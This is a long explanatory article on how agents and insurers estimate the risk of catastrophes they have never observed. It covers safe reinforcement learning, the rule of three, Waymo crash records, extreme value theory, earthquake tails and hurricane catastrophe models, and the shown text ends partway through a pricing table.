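# How agents can learn to avoid catastrophes they have never experienced

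## Why trial and error cannot teach an agent about rare catastrophes

A system that learns from experience tries things, measures the results and adjusts. This works well for most skills, but not for avoiding a *catastrophe*, an outcome so harmful or irreversible that the system must not learn about it by causing it. Examples include a fatal car crash and a surgical robot cutting through an artery. How a system can learn to avoid such outcomes without experiencing them is an open problem in machine learning, but insurers have faced a version of it for much longer. A company that sells hurricane cover may have a century of claims data that includes no storm large enough to bankrupt it. Insurers respond by estimating extreme losses from smaller ones (peaks over threshold) and by simulating thousands of storms that never happened (event sets). Machine-learning researchers have begun to use similar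 methods. It is much less clear how reliable the resulting estimates are in the *tail*, the part of a probability distribution that contains the rarest and most extreme outcomes.

### Agents, rewards and costs

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over time, such as a driving program, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent is in a state sₜ at step t, takes an action aₜ and receives a numerical reward rₜ. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, E(Σ γᵗrₜ), where a factor γ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as one taxi ride.

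Designers who worry about safety often add another number at each step, a cost cₜ. They then train the agent to earn as much reward as it can while its expected *cumulative cost*, E(Σ γᵗcₜ), stays below a limit.

A rare catastrophe barely changes an average taken over many episodes. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 episodes. It adds only 0.1 to the expected penalty per episode, and a batch of 1,000 training episodes contains no crash about nine times out of ten. In those batches, the measured penalty from crashes is zero, so training gives the agent no signal to avoid them.

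### The assumption that every error is recoverable

Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees rely on trying essentially every behaviour to see what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and it can find out which is which only by choosing one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without a further assumption or an outside source of knowledge.

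Learning theory usually assumes either that something resets the agent to its starting point after each episode or that the agent can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has entered Hell performs perfectly, because all actions there are equally bad.

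The standard measure of an agent's performance is *regret*, the gap between its total reward and that of some reference policy, and theorists ask that average regret per step shrink towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this standard still permits many errors. An agent that errs 1,000 times in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1%, but any one of those errors could be fatal. They argue that where errors can be fatal, the goal should be to drive the total probability of catastrophe over the whole run towards zero.

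An earlier paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), gives a bleaker result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually approach optimal behaviour in any environment a computer could simulate. Such agents must keep trying everything, infinitely often. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any given event will either happen or pass permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". Exploring less does not solve the problem, because simple schemes that take random actions at a declining rate can miss very rare features of the environment altogether.

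The assumption that errors are recoverable holds in a simulator, where a crash does no harm and resetting takes one line of code. But a simulator contains only the hazards its builders put in, and Plaut and his co-authors expect sufficiently general agents to meet situations after release that no laboratory had prepared them for.

### Learning after the first catastrophe

A modest alternative is to let the agent make each mistake only once. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent with a *shield*, a filter that blocks certain actions in certain states. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the shield adds the state and action to a table, and the agent can never choose that action in that state again.

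One experiment used a grid world where reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000 and ended the episode. The agent could not see the lava, only a code that identified the current layout, so nothing it learned about one layout carried over to another. The shielded agent never repeated a mistake and quickly found the best policy, while every unshielded algorithm repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm became so cautious that they almost stopped moving. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

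This helps a fleet of cars, since one car's crash protects all the others. But each entry is added to the table only after a catastrophe, and the grid world alone had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava layouts. The method also requires someone to identify the action at fault, which may have come long before the damage. If a crash becomes unavoidable ten steps before impact, the action from ten steps back must go in the table. In the experiments, the environment gave the agent this label. Shperberg and his co-authors suggest replacing the table with a trained classifier, which could block new mistakes that resemble old ones but could also allow a mistake that the table would have blocked.

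### What a clean record proves

A long run without a catastrophe can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. If each episode ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n episodes in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per episode, which may be unacceptably high, therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without one.

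We can also use the formula to find which values of p are plausible after a clean record. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*.

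In the example, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 3 in 10,000. If the agent then runs for a million episodes in service, its earlier record without catastrophes is compatible with up to about 300 catastrophes. The true rate would produce about 100.

In an early medical example, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series.

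Driverless taxis now provide clean records on a larger scale. Waymo runs them in five US areas and publishes its crash rates and the miles driven without a human driver. Through March 2026, it had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of those areas. The table applies the rule of three to those three records and compares the results with the rate for human drivers in the same areas.

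| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Human rate of serious crashes, per million miles | 95% upper bound from the clean record | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 29% |

The cars have had no serious crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but the Atlanta record alone cannot rule out a rate twice the human one.

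Deaths are rarer still, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's total of 220.6 million miles across all five areas still falls short of it. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also cautioned that the worst crashes are so infrequent that the counts remain small.

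Tests of language models follow the same arithmetic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers an evaluator who thinks two harm rates are equally likely, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a test of 520 prompts with no harmful responses cuts the probability of that rate from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result cuts it only to about 44%. A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful responses cannot halve its odds.

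All of this assumes that the trials are independent and share the same p. A learning agent violates the second assumption because every update changes its policy, which can change p. Last month's episodes without a catastrophe tested an earlier policy.

Treating 3/n as an estimate of p is also risky, because 3/n is only an upper limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds, adopted out of caution, can backfire in later decisions. Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior belief about p, do not settle the matter, because different priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 10,000 clean episodes, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives half that. If a catastrophe costs $100 million, the expected loss per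 episode is $5,000 under Jeffreys' prior, $10,000 under the uniform prior and $30,000 if someone uses the rule-of-three bound. The paper recommends putting everything else one knows into the prior, and for catastrophes that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the count of zero.

### Three meanings of "never experienced"

The other knowledge an agent can use depends on why the catastrophe is missing from the record. A self-driving car, for example, may never have had a fatal crash.

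(a) *The process can produce the event, but the sample was too small to contain it.* Suppose that on the roads where the car already drives, on one trip in ten million, a child runs out from behind a van just as the car reaches it. With enough trips, the car would eventually encounter this even if nothing about the world changed.

(b) *The event is of a known kind but stronger than any on record.* The car has driven through rain many times, but never through rain as heavy as tonight's. The record is useful here because it includes how the brakes performed in lighter rain, but we can only assume that the trend continues beyond the heaviest rain on record.

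(c) *The event has a different cause.* A software update introduces a brake fault that causes a crash. No amount of driving before the update could have revealed the fault, because the process that generated the earlier data could not have caused this crash.

These categories can overlap, since a longer record might have included the heaviest rain in a century. But the distinction between (a) and (c) matters a great deal in practice. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) draws it for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before the models answer billions a day. Tests miss some failures merely because they include far fewer queries than the deployment. They miss others because users ask different things from the testers, and a larger test of the same kind would miss those too. The rule of three covers only (a), so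 a car company that quotes it after a software update is giving a bound on the failure rate of the old software.

### Describing and checking the tail

A failure rate counts all catastrophes equally, so when losses differ in size, we need other measures to describe the tail. Suppose that out of 1,000 episodes, 990 each have a loss of 1, nine each have a loss of 100, and one has a loss of 10,000.

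A *quantile* is the smallest level that losses stay at or below in at least a given share of cases. If L is the loss, q(α) is the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α. In the example, q(0.99) is 1 and q(0.999) is 100. The more a system will be used, the higher the relevant quantile. If it will handle a million queries, its design must account for losses that occur in only one query in a million.

Quantiles ignore how bad things get beyond them. If the worst episode had cost a million instead of 10,000, neither figure would change. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) repairs this by averaging the losses in a stated worst fraction of cases:

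CVaR(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1.

In the example, the worst 1% of episodes are the ten with the largest losses, and their average loss is (9 × 100 + 10,000)/10 = 1,090. Almost all of that average comes from the single loss of 10,000. If a loss that large happens on average once in 1,000 episodes, another sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and the average for the worst 1% will then be 100 or less.

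A *risk estimator* is a learned function that gives the probability or cost of a catastrophe for a state, action or input. The basic test of an estimator that gives probabilities is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If f(x) is the probability that the estimator assigns to case x, calibration requires P(catastrophe | f(x) = s) = s for every value s. If a calibrated estimator assigns 1% to each of 2,000 cases, about 20 of them should end in catastrophe. If 60 did, that would indicate that the estimator understates the risk.

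*Tail calibration* is the same agreement for extreme outcomes, and it is far harder to check. Suppose the estimator assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure to each of 10,000 cases. We would expect one failure, but seeing none would not be surprising. Even if the true rate were three times the estimate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 observed failures. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, observing that many catastrophes would take about 960,000 episodes.

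## Estimating extreme losses from smaller ones: peaks over threshold

Few insurers could survive the 96 catastrophes needed to estimate their rate to within 20%, but insurers do have records of many large losses that they survived. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives conditions under which those losses can be used to estimate the chance of worse ones. The main method, *peaks over threshold*, fits a curve to only the large losses and extends it past the largest one on record.

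Peaks over threshold suits a common type of insurance, the excess-of-loss contract, under which a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) pays the part of each claim above an agreed amount. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) point out in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* that pricing such a contract requires estimating how far claims exceed a high level, which is what the method estimates.

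### The four steps

Suppose an insurer has 50 years of records, with 25 losses above $1bn. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, here $1bn.
2. Keep only the losses above u, and subtract u from each. A loss of $1.7bn leaves an *excess* of $0.7bn.
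3. Fit a *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD) to the excesses. This means estimating a scale σ, in dollars, and a *shape parameter* ξ, which sets how heavy the tail is.
4. Use the fitted curve to estimate losses beyond the data.

Under the GPD, the probability that an excess is at most y is

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0, and G(y) = 1 − e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0.

The reason for using this curve is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. Its condition concerns maxima. Take the largest of n independent losses from the same distribution F, subtract a number bₙ and divide by a positive number aₙ. For some choice of these numbers, the distribution of the result must approach a fixed curve as n grows, and that curve must not put all its probability on one value. If so, there is a positive function σ(u) for which

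sup |F_u(y) − G(y)| → 0 as u → x_F.

Here F_u is the true distribution of excesses over the threshold u, G is the GPD with shape ξ and scale σ(u), and x_F is the largest possible loss, which may be infinite. The supremum is the largest gap between F_u and G over all excesses from 0 to x_F − u, and it shrinks to zero as u rises toward x_F. Most continuous textbook distributions, including the normal and the lognormal, meet the condition, but some discrete ones, such as the Poisson, do not.

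The theorem describes a limit as the threshold rises, and a real threshold may be far from that limit. For normally distributed data the limiting shape is ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that convergence is so slow that fits give a negative ξ in practice. The theorem also bounds the difference between the true probability of an excess and the GPD's estimate, not their ratio. If the true chance of some excess is 1 in 100,000 and the GPD gives 1 in 1,000, the difference is less than 0.001, but the estimate is a hundred times too high.

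### What the shape parameter means

If ξ is below zero, losses have an upper limit of u + σ/|ξ|. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional σ. If ξ is above zero, the tail follows a power law and eventually falls much more slowly than an exponential one. The chance that an excess is greater than 10σ is zero for ξ = −0.1, about 1 in 22,000 for ξ = 0 and 1 in 36 for ξ = 0.5.

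The mean excess, σ/(1 − ξ), becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1, and the variance, σ²/[(1 − ξ)²(1 − 2ξ)], becomes infinite when ξ reaches ½. When the mean is infinite, the average of the recorded losses never converges, because eventually a new loss is large enough to pull it up again.

### Return levels and the average loss beyond them

The fitted GPD describes the size of losses above u but not their frequency, as the Society of Actuaries' *Modeling Extreme Events* stresses. The frequency comes from a separate count. In the example it is λ = 25/50, or 0.5 losses above $1bn a year. The expected number of losses above x in a year is then λ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for x gives the *return level*, the loss that the insurer should expect to see exceeded once in T years on average:

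x_T = u + (σ/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1].

When ξ = 0, this becomes u + σ ln(λT).

A return period is only an average, and the insurer's 50 years have a 78% chance of containing no 1-in-200-year loss.

The same parameters give the CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

CVaR(α) = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], where s = P(X > u)/(1 − α).

The formula requires ξ to be below 1, since otherwise the average is infinite, and the quantile q(α) must lie above the threshold.

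Suppose that σ is $1bn. On average, 200 years bring 100 losses above $1bn, so one in 100 of those losses exceeds the 200-year level, and s = 100. The results depend heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | 200-year loss | Average of losses beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $6.8bn | $8.6bn |
| 0.3 | $10.9bn | $16.6bn |
| 0.5 | $19.0bn | $39.0bn |

The insurer can barely distinguish these three cases from its own records. The three curves predict that 10, 10 and 11 of the 25 losses above $1bn will be above $2bn.

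### Estimating the shape

The standard way to fit a GPD is *maximum likelihood*, which finds the values of ξ and σ that make the recorded excesses most probable. Belzile and Davison give the variance of the resulting estimate of ξ as roughly (1 + ξ)²/k for a large number k of excesses. With 25 excesses and ξ near 0.3, the standard error is therefore about 1.3/5 = 0.26. Within one standard error, ξ ranges from 0.04 to 0.56, and the 200-year loss from about $6bn to $23bn. A 95% interval for ξ widens the range of losses to between $4bn and $51bn. These ranges treat σ as known. In a real fit σ is uncertain too, but an overestimate of ξ tends to come with an underestimate of σ, so the two errors partly cancel.

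More data would reduce the standard error, but slowly. To get it down to 0.05, the insurer would need about 680 losses above $1bn, which would take about 1,350 years to collect.

The *method of moments* is simpler. It chooses the GPD whose mean and variance match those of the recorded excesses, which gives

ξ = ½ − (mean²)/(2 × variance).

This takes almost no computing, which helps when a program must refit the tail thousands of times. But the second term is always positive, so the estimate can never reach ½. This limit exists because any finite sample has a finite variance, while a GPD with ξ of ½ or more has an infinite one. With 25 excesses, the highest possible estimate is 0.48, even if 24 of them are close to zero and the other is enormous. If the true ξ is 0.8, the estimate will be too low however much data there is.

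This limit matters for insurance. Albrecher and Beirlant report estimates of ξ between 0.8 and 1.1 for large marine liability claims. Maximum likelihood can return such values, but it can be badly biased in small samples, and in Belzile and Davison's simulations its performance declined once ξ reached ½. They consider such heavy tails rare in applications, but the marine claims and some catastrophe losses are exceptions.

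A third method, *Hill's estimator*, estimates ξ by averaging ln(x/u) over the losses x above the threshold u. Its variance is about ξ²/k, so in the example its standard error would be 0.06 instead of 0.26. The extra precision comes from assuming that the tail is a pure power law above u. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far from the truth despite its small standard error.

Insurers also must fit tails to losses they know only in part. A reinsurer may learn that a claim exceeded the limit of its contract but not by how much, and some claims take decades to settle. Treating the amount paid so far as the final loss makes the tail look too light. Albrecher and Beirlant describe a correction that divides Hill's estimate by the share of the largest losses whose exact size is known. For a set of 1,500 liability claims, of which 34 were incomplete, this and two similar corrections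 gave estimates of ξ between 0.5 and 1.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold keeps more losses, which reduces the variance of the estimates. But it also includes ordinary losses that the GPD may not fit, which can bias the estimates. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer losses to fit, so the variance increases.

One common aid is the *mean-excess plot*. For each candidate threshold v, the analyst averages the amounts by which losses exceed v. If the excesses over u follow a GPD with ξ below 1, then the expected value of this average is

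e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)]/(1 − ξ) for every v above u.

This is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), so the analyst looks for the point above which the plot becomes straight. For ξ = 0.3 the slope is 0.43, so above that point each $1bn increase in v raises the expected excess over v by $0.43bn. The plot is also useful for pricing, because the expected cost of unlimited cover above v is e(v) × P(X > v). It is least reliable on the far right, where straightness matters most, because each point there averages only a few losses.

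Analysts can choose the threshold with goodness-of-fit tests instead of by eye. They fit a GPD at each of several thresholds, test whether the excesses could plausibly have come from it, and take the lowest threshold that passes. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) presents such a procedure for rainfall maps, which can require separate fits at hundreds of weather stations.

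Passing such a test is only weak evidence that the curve fits the far tail. *Combination of traditional and parametric insurance* (2025) fitted a GPD to US tornado losses from 2016 to 2023 and obtained a p-value of 0.902, so the test gave no reason to reject the curve. But *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) cautions that failing to reject a GPD does not show that the losses follow one. When there are few excesses, a test will often fail to reject a wrong curve.

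Belzile and Davison compared 35 ways of choosing a threshold, using summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. The 14 methods that fitted a GPD or an extension of it chose thresholds from 14 mm, with 663 excesses, to 53 mm, with 34. Even so, their estimates of the 100-year daily rainfall were all between 108 and 125 mm. The other 21 methods, nearly all of which used Hill's estimator, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is plainly wrong, since about 45 days in the record were wetter than 48 mm.

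The agreement among the GPD fits is encouraging, but they all used the same rainfall record, and their estimates of ξ were only 0.07 to 0.24. Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because ordinary values blend gradually into extreme ones. Analysts still tend to pick one and treat it as known. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) reports that this leads to poorly calibrated uncertainty about return levels, and proposes including uncertainty about the threshold in the final estimate.

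### Hurricane losses and infinite means

*Prediction and estimation of random variables with infinite mean or variance* (2023) fitted a tail to 207 US hurricane losses from 1900 to 2005, which earlier researchers had adjusted to make storms from different decades comparable. The largest loss was $139.5bn, from the Great Miami hurricane of 1926, and 180 of the 207 were below $10bn. The fitted curve was P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−1.046), with x in billions of dollars. This is a GPD with a threshold of zero and ξ = 1/1.046, or about 0.96.

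Such a tail has a finite mean but an infinite variance. The mean is about $22bn per hurricane, but the exponent has a standard error of about 0.07. Raising the exponent by one standard error cuts the mean to $8bn, and lowering it by one makes the mean infinite. Applying the return-level formula to the fitted curve gives a 200-year loss of about $300bn, more than twice the largest on record.

The fit also shows the danger of a low threshold. The curve predicts about 17 losses above $10bn, but the record contains 27. Because the fit uses every hurricane, the many small losses largely determine ξ, and they predict the large ones poorly.

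Other catastrophe losses may have even heavier tails. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects published tail exponents, which equal 1/ξ. They are 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses (ξ of 0.7 to 1.7) and about 0.7 for some wind losses (ξ of about 1.4). *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) estimates infinite means for losses in New York, California and Florida.

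No real loss can have an infinite mean, because a storm cannot destroy more property than exists. The power law must therefore break down at some size, though possibly one too large to matter to the insurer. Albrecher and Beirlant find signs of an upper limit in German flood losses from 1980 to 2013. The data follow a power law at first but fall below it among the 15 largest annual losses, and the estimated maximum is 0.28% of the value of all buildings. Norwegian fire claims also fall below a power law near the top, though without a sharp limit. Insurers can keep their expected cost finite, whatever ξ is, by writing a maximum payment into the contract.

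### Earthquakes and the dispute over the largest possible one

Earthquake catalogues contain far more events than loss records do. In the 1940s the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described a simple pattern in them, now called the *Gutenberg–Richter law*:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where N(m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more in a region and period. The slope b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more are about ten times rarer than those of magnitude 7 or more. According to *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax and of the Tail*, the law is very accurate for small and moderate earthquakes over large regions, but how to describe the largest ones remains unsettled.

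Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so ξ depends on whether the analyst measures an earthquake by its magnitude or by its physical size, the *seismic moment*. The moment depends on the area of fault that slips, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. In magnitudes, the law has an exponential tail, with ξ = 0. Each unit of magnitude multiplies the moment by about 32, which turns the exponential into a power law. *Rigorous statistical detection and characterization of a deviation from the Gutenberg-Richter distribution* gives b = 3/(2ξ). With b = 1, ξ is 1.5 and the mean moment is infinite. An infinite mean is impossible, because the Earth's plates move only a few centimetres a year and can supply only a finite amount of moment.

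The law must therefore fail for the largest earthquakes, but seismologists disagree about how. Some assume a hard maximum magnitude for each region. Others prefer a gradual taper, in which earthquakes beyond a "corner" magnitude become steadily rarer than the law predicts but never impossible. *Characterization of the tail of the distribution of earthquake magnitudes* (2008) attributes this disagreement to the large statistical uncertainty in every proposal.

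In subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, about 20 of the largest earthquakes depart visibly from a fitted GPD. But when Pisarenko and Sornette compared earlier proposals for how the tail ends in *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, they found it practically impossible to prefer one. More recently, *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) compared six models and found that the tapered law scored best, though a version that added a separate group of extreme earthquakes did about equally well.

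The choice has practical consequences. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off Tohoku in Japan. According to *Tohoku earthquake prediction* (2012), it and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300bn of damage. Seismologists had expected a magnitude of 7 to 8 along that stretch of the plate boundary. Statistical estimates of the largest possible earthquake were available, including one in *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009), which applied extreme value theory to Japan's catalogue for 1923 to 2007. But if a region has a magnitude 9 earthquake once in 500 years on average, an 85-year catalogue has an 84% chance of containing none.

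*The Size of the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* attributes the surprise partly to a pattern in the data available in 1980. All the magnitude 9 earthquakes known then had happened where a young plate was sinking quickly, which suggested that other zones could not produce them. The paper argues that the record was misleading because an earthquake may break one segment of a plate boundary or several at once, and the rarer multi-segment ruptures are the largest. A model that takes a hard maximum magnitude from a short record gives such an earthquake zero probability, while one that tapers the probability at high magnitudes still allows for it.

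### When the past is a poor sample of the future

The standard fit assumes that losses are independent, come from a stable process and have the same kind of tail. Catastrophe data can violate all of these assumptions.

Extreme events often arrive in clusters, such as several storms in one season or the aftershocks of an earthquake. Analysts commonly keep only the largest event in each cluster, the "peak" that gives the method its name. If the insurer's 25 losses came in closely linked pairs, they would carry about as much information as 12 or 13 independent losses, and the standard error of ξ would rise from 0.26 to about 0.37. Belzile and Davison found that ignoring such dependence can also strongly bias return levels. Removing aftershocks may not be enough if the sizes of earthquakes are linked as well as their timing. Sornette and Petrillo (2026), in *Earthquake magnitude dependence*,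 examine a law in which a triggered earthquake's magnitude depends on that of the earthquake that triggered it.

A changing climate, or more building in exposed places, undermines the assumption of stability. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) shows that yearly US losses from severe storms trended upward between 1980 and 2024, even after adjusting for inflation. In the worked example with ξ = 0.3, if losses above $1bn became twice as frequent, the 200-year loss would rise from $10.9bn to $14.0bn. If σ doubled instead, it would rise to $20.9bn. Analysts can let the threshold or the parameters change over time, but then they must estimate the trend from the same few extremes and assume that it will continue.

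The assumption of a single kind of tail is the hardest to check. Suppose that all 25 losses came from wind damage, and that a stronger storm would also break a flood barrier. Even if the wind losses fit a GPD perfectly, an analyst could not use them to predict the jump in damage when the barrier fails. Pisarenko and Sornette note that departures from the GPD among the largest losses in a large sample can signal such a new regime, but an analyst can see them only after some losses from that regime have happened.

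These assumptions determine which of the three kinds of unseen catastrophe the method can handle. It was designed for (b), an event of a known kind but stronger than any on record. A car company could use it to estimate braking distances in the heaviest rain in a century from braking distances in lesser storms, provided the tyres do not start to behave differently as the rain gets heavier.

The method can help with (a), an event missing only because the sample is small, if near misses can be measured. The company could record how close its cars come to pedestrians and use the closest passes to estimate the probability of a collision. But there may be no near misses to record for a child who runs out from behind a van, because on every other trip nobody was there.

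No choice of threshold or estimator lets the method account for (c), an event with a different cause, such as the brake fault. To include causes that are missing from the record, insurers have to simulate them.

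## Simulating disasters that have not happened: catastrophe models

A *catastrophe model* is a program that simulates thousands of disasters and calculates what each would cost a particular insurer. It starts from the physical process, such as a storm crossing a coast, and calculates the resulting loss, whereas peaks over threshold extrapolates from past losses. It can therefore include a stronger storm than any on record, newly built houses or a cause of damage that has never led to a claim, but only if someone has added them to the model. Insurers use the results to set prices, limit how much they cover in one area and decide how much capital they need.

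### One hurricane, from landfall to claim

Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes the structure of most catastrophe models, a chain of modules in which each passes its results to the next. Suppose one of the simulated disasters is a hurricane that comes ashore in Florida.

The hurricane comes from the *event set*, a catalogue of simulated disasters, each with an annual rate. This one has a rate of 0.02 per year, so in the model it occurs about once every 50 years on average. Its entry gives the storm's track, its size, and its strength along that track.

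The *hazard module* calculates the conditions at each place the storm passes. It moves the storm forward in short steps, perhaps 15 minutes each, and records the strongest three-second gust at every point on a grid. It allows for hills, trees and buildings that slow the wind. For an earthquake, the equivalent measure is often the peak acceleration of the ground, which depends on the soil.

The *exposure* data list what the insurer covers. The essential facts about a building are its location and insured value, but its age, construction and roof type also help. Here the insurer covers 2,000 houses near the coast, and each would cost $275,000 to rebuild.

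The *vulnerability module* contains curves that give the average share of a building's value lost at each gust speed. Modellers derive them from engineering studies and past claims. Similar houses can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so the module must also include the spread around the average. Suppose the curve gives an average loss of 20% for these houses in this storm, with half of them undamaged and the other half losing 40% of their value.

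Finally, the *financial module* applies the policy terms. If each owner pays the first $10,000 of damage, the insurer owes nothing on 1,000 houses and $100,000 on each of the others, or $100m in total. Subtracting $10,000 from the average damage of $55,000 instead would give a total of only $90m, so Oasis LMF's software draws random damage for each building and applies the terms to the individual losses.

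The model repeats these steps for every event in the set, which gives the insurer a list of losses and their annual rates. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013), the firms that sell the models fix the event set in advance. Two insurers with the same model therefore test themselves against the same storms.

### Building an event set from a short record

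A typical event set covers 10,000 simulated years. Latchman explains in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* that these are 10,000 possible versions of a single year, such as the one a policy covers, and not a forecast of the next 10,000 years.

The historical record behind them is much shorter. Bloemendaal, Haigh and colleagues (2020), in *Generation of a global synthetic tropical cyclone hazard dataset using STORM*, used 38 years of satellite-era records to simulate 10,000 years of tropical cyclones, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. For each simulated year, their program does the following:

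1. It draws the number of storms from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. The mean is the historical average, which is 10.8 a year in the North Atlantic.
2. It gives each storm a month and a starting point, favouring those in which real storms have formed.
3. It moves the storm every three hours. The next step in longitude is a₀ + a₁ × (the last step) + ε, so the storm tends to keep its course but with a random change ε. The formula for latitude has one more term, because storms move differently at different latitudes.
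4. It changes the pressure at the storm's centre by a similar formula. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Storms tend to weaken as they approach the greatest intensity that the sea temperature can sustain, and also after several hours over land.
5. It converts the pressure P into a wind speed, V = a(P_env − P)^b, where P_env is the pressure of the surrounding air.

The coefficients are fitted to the real storms. In the North Atlantic, the method turns about 410 real storms into roughly 108,000 simulated ones. Many hurricanes in the event set will hit a town that no real hurricane has hit since 1980, because storms that passed it by could have taken slightly different tracks. The method is a good way to handle a catastrophe that is missing from the record only because the record is short.

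However, the simulated years contain no new information about the climate. If 1980 to 2018 was unusually quiet, all 10,000 years will be too quiet, and simulating 100,000 years would reproduce the same error more precisely. The limit on storm intensity also depends partly on the strongest storms observed at each sea temperature. *The Imperial College Storm Model (IRIS) Dataset* (Sparks and Toumi, 2024) builds another 10,000-year set from 42 years of data, but simulates each storm only from its peak intensity onwards, to reduce bias.

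Earthquake modellers can use evidence much older than their earthquake records. Geologists map faults and measure how fast the two sides move past each other. If the sides of a fault move 1 cm a year on average, and all the movement happens in ruptures of 4 m, the fault must rupture about once in 400 years, even if nobody has recorded a rupture there. Modellers add smaller earthquakes using the Gutenberg–Richter law, and place some of them away from known faults. They must also include larger, rarer earthquakes that break several segments of a fault at once.

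### From an event set to a price

Suppose that the insurer's event set contains only three hurricanes, including the $100m storm above. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Annual rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Yearly chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 2.6% | 39 years |
| 0.005 | 400 | 2 | 0.6% | 167 years |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

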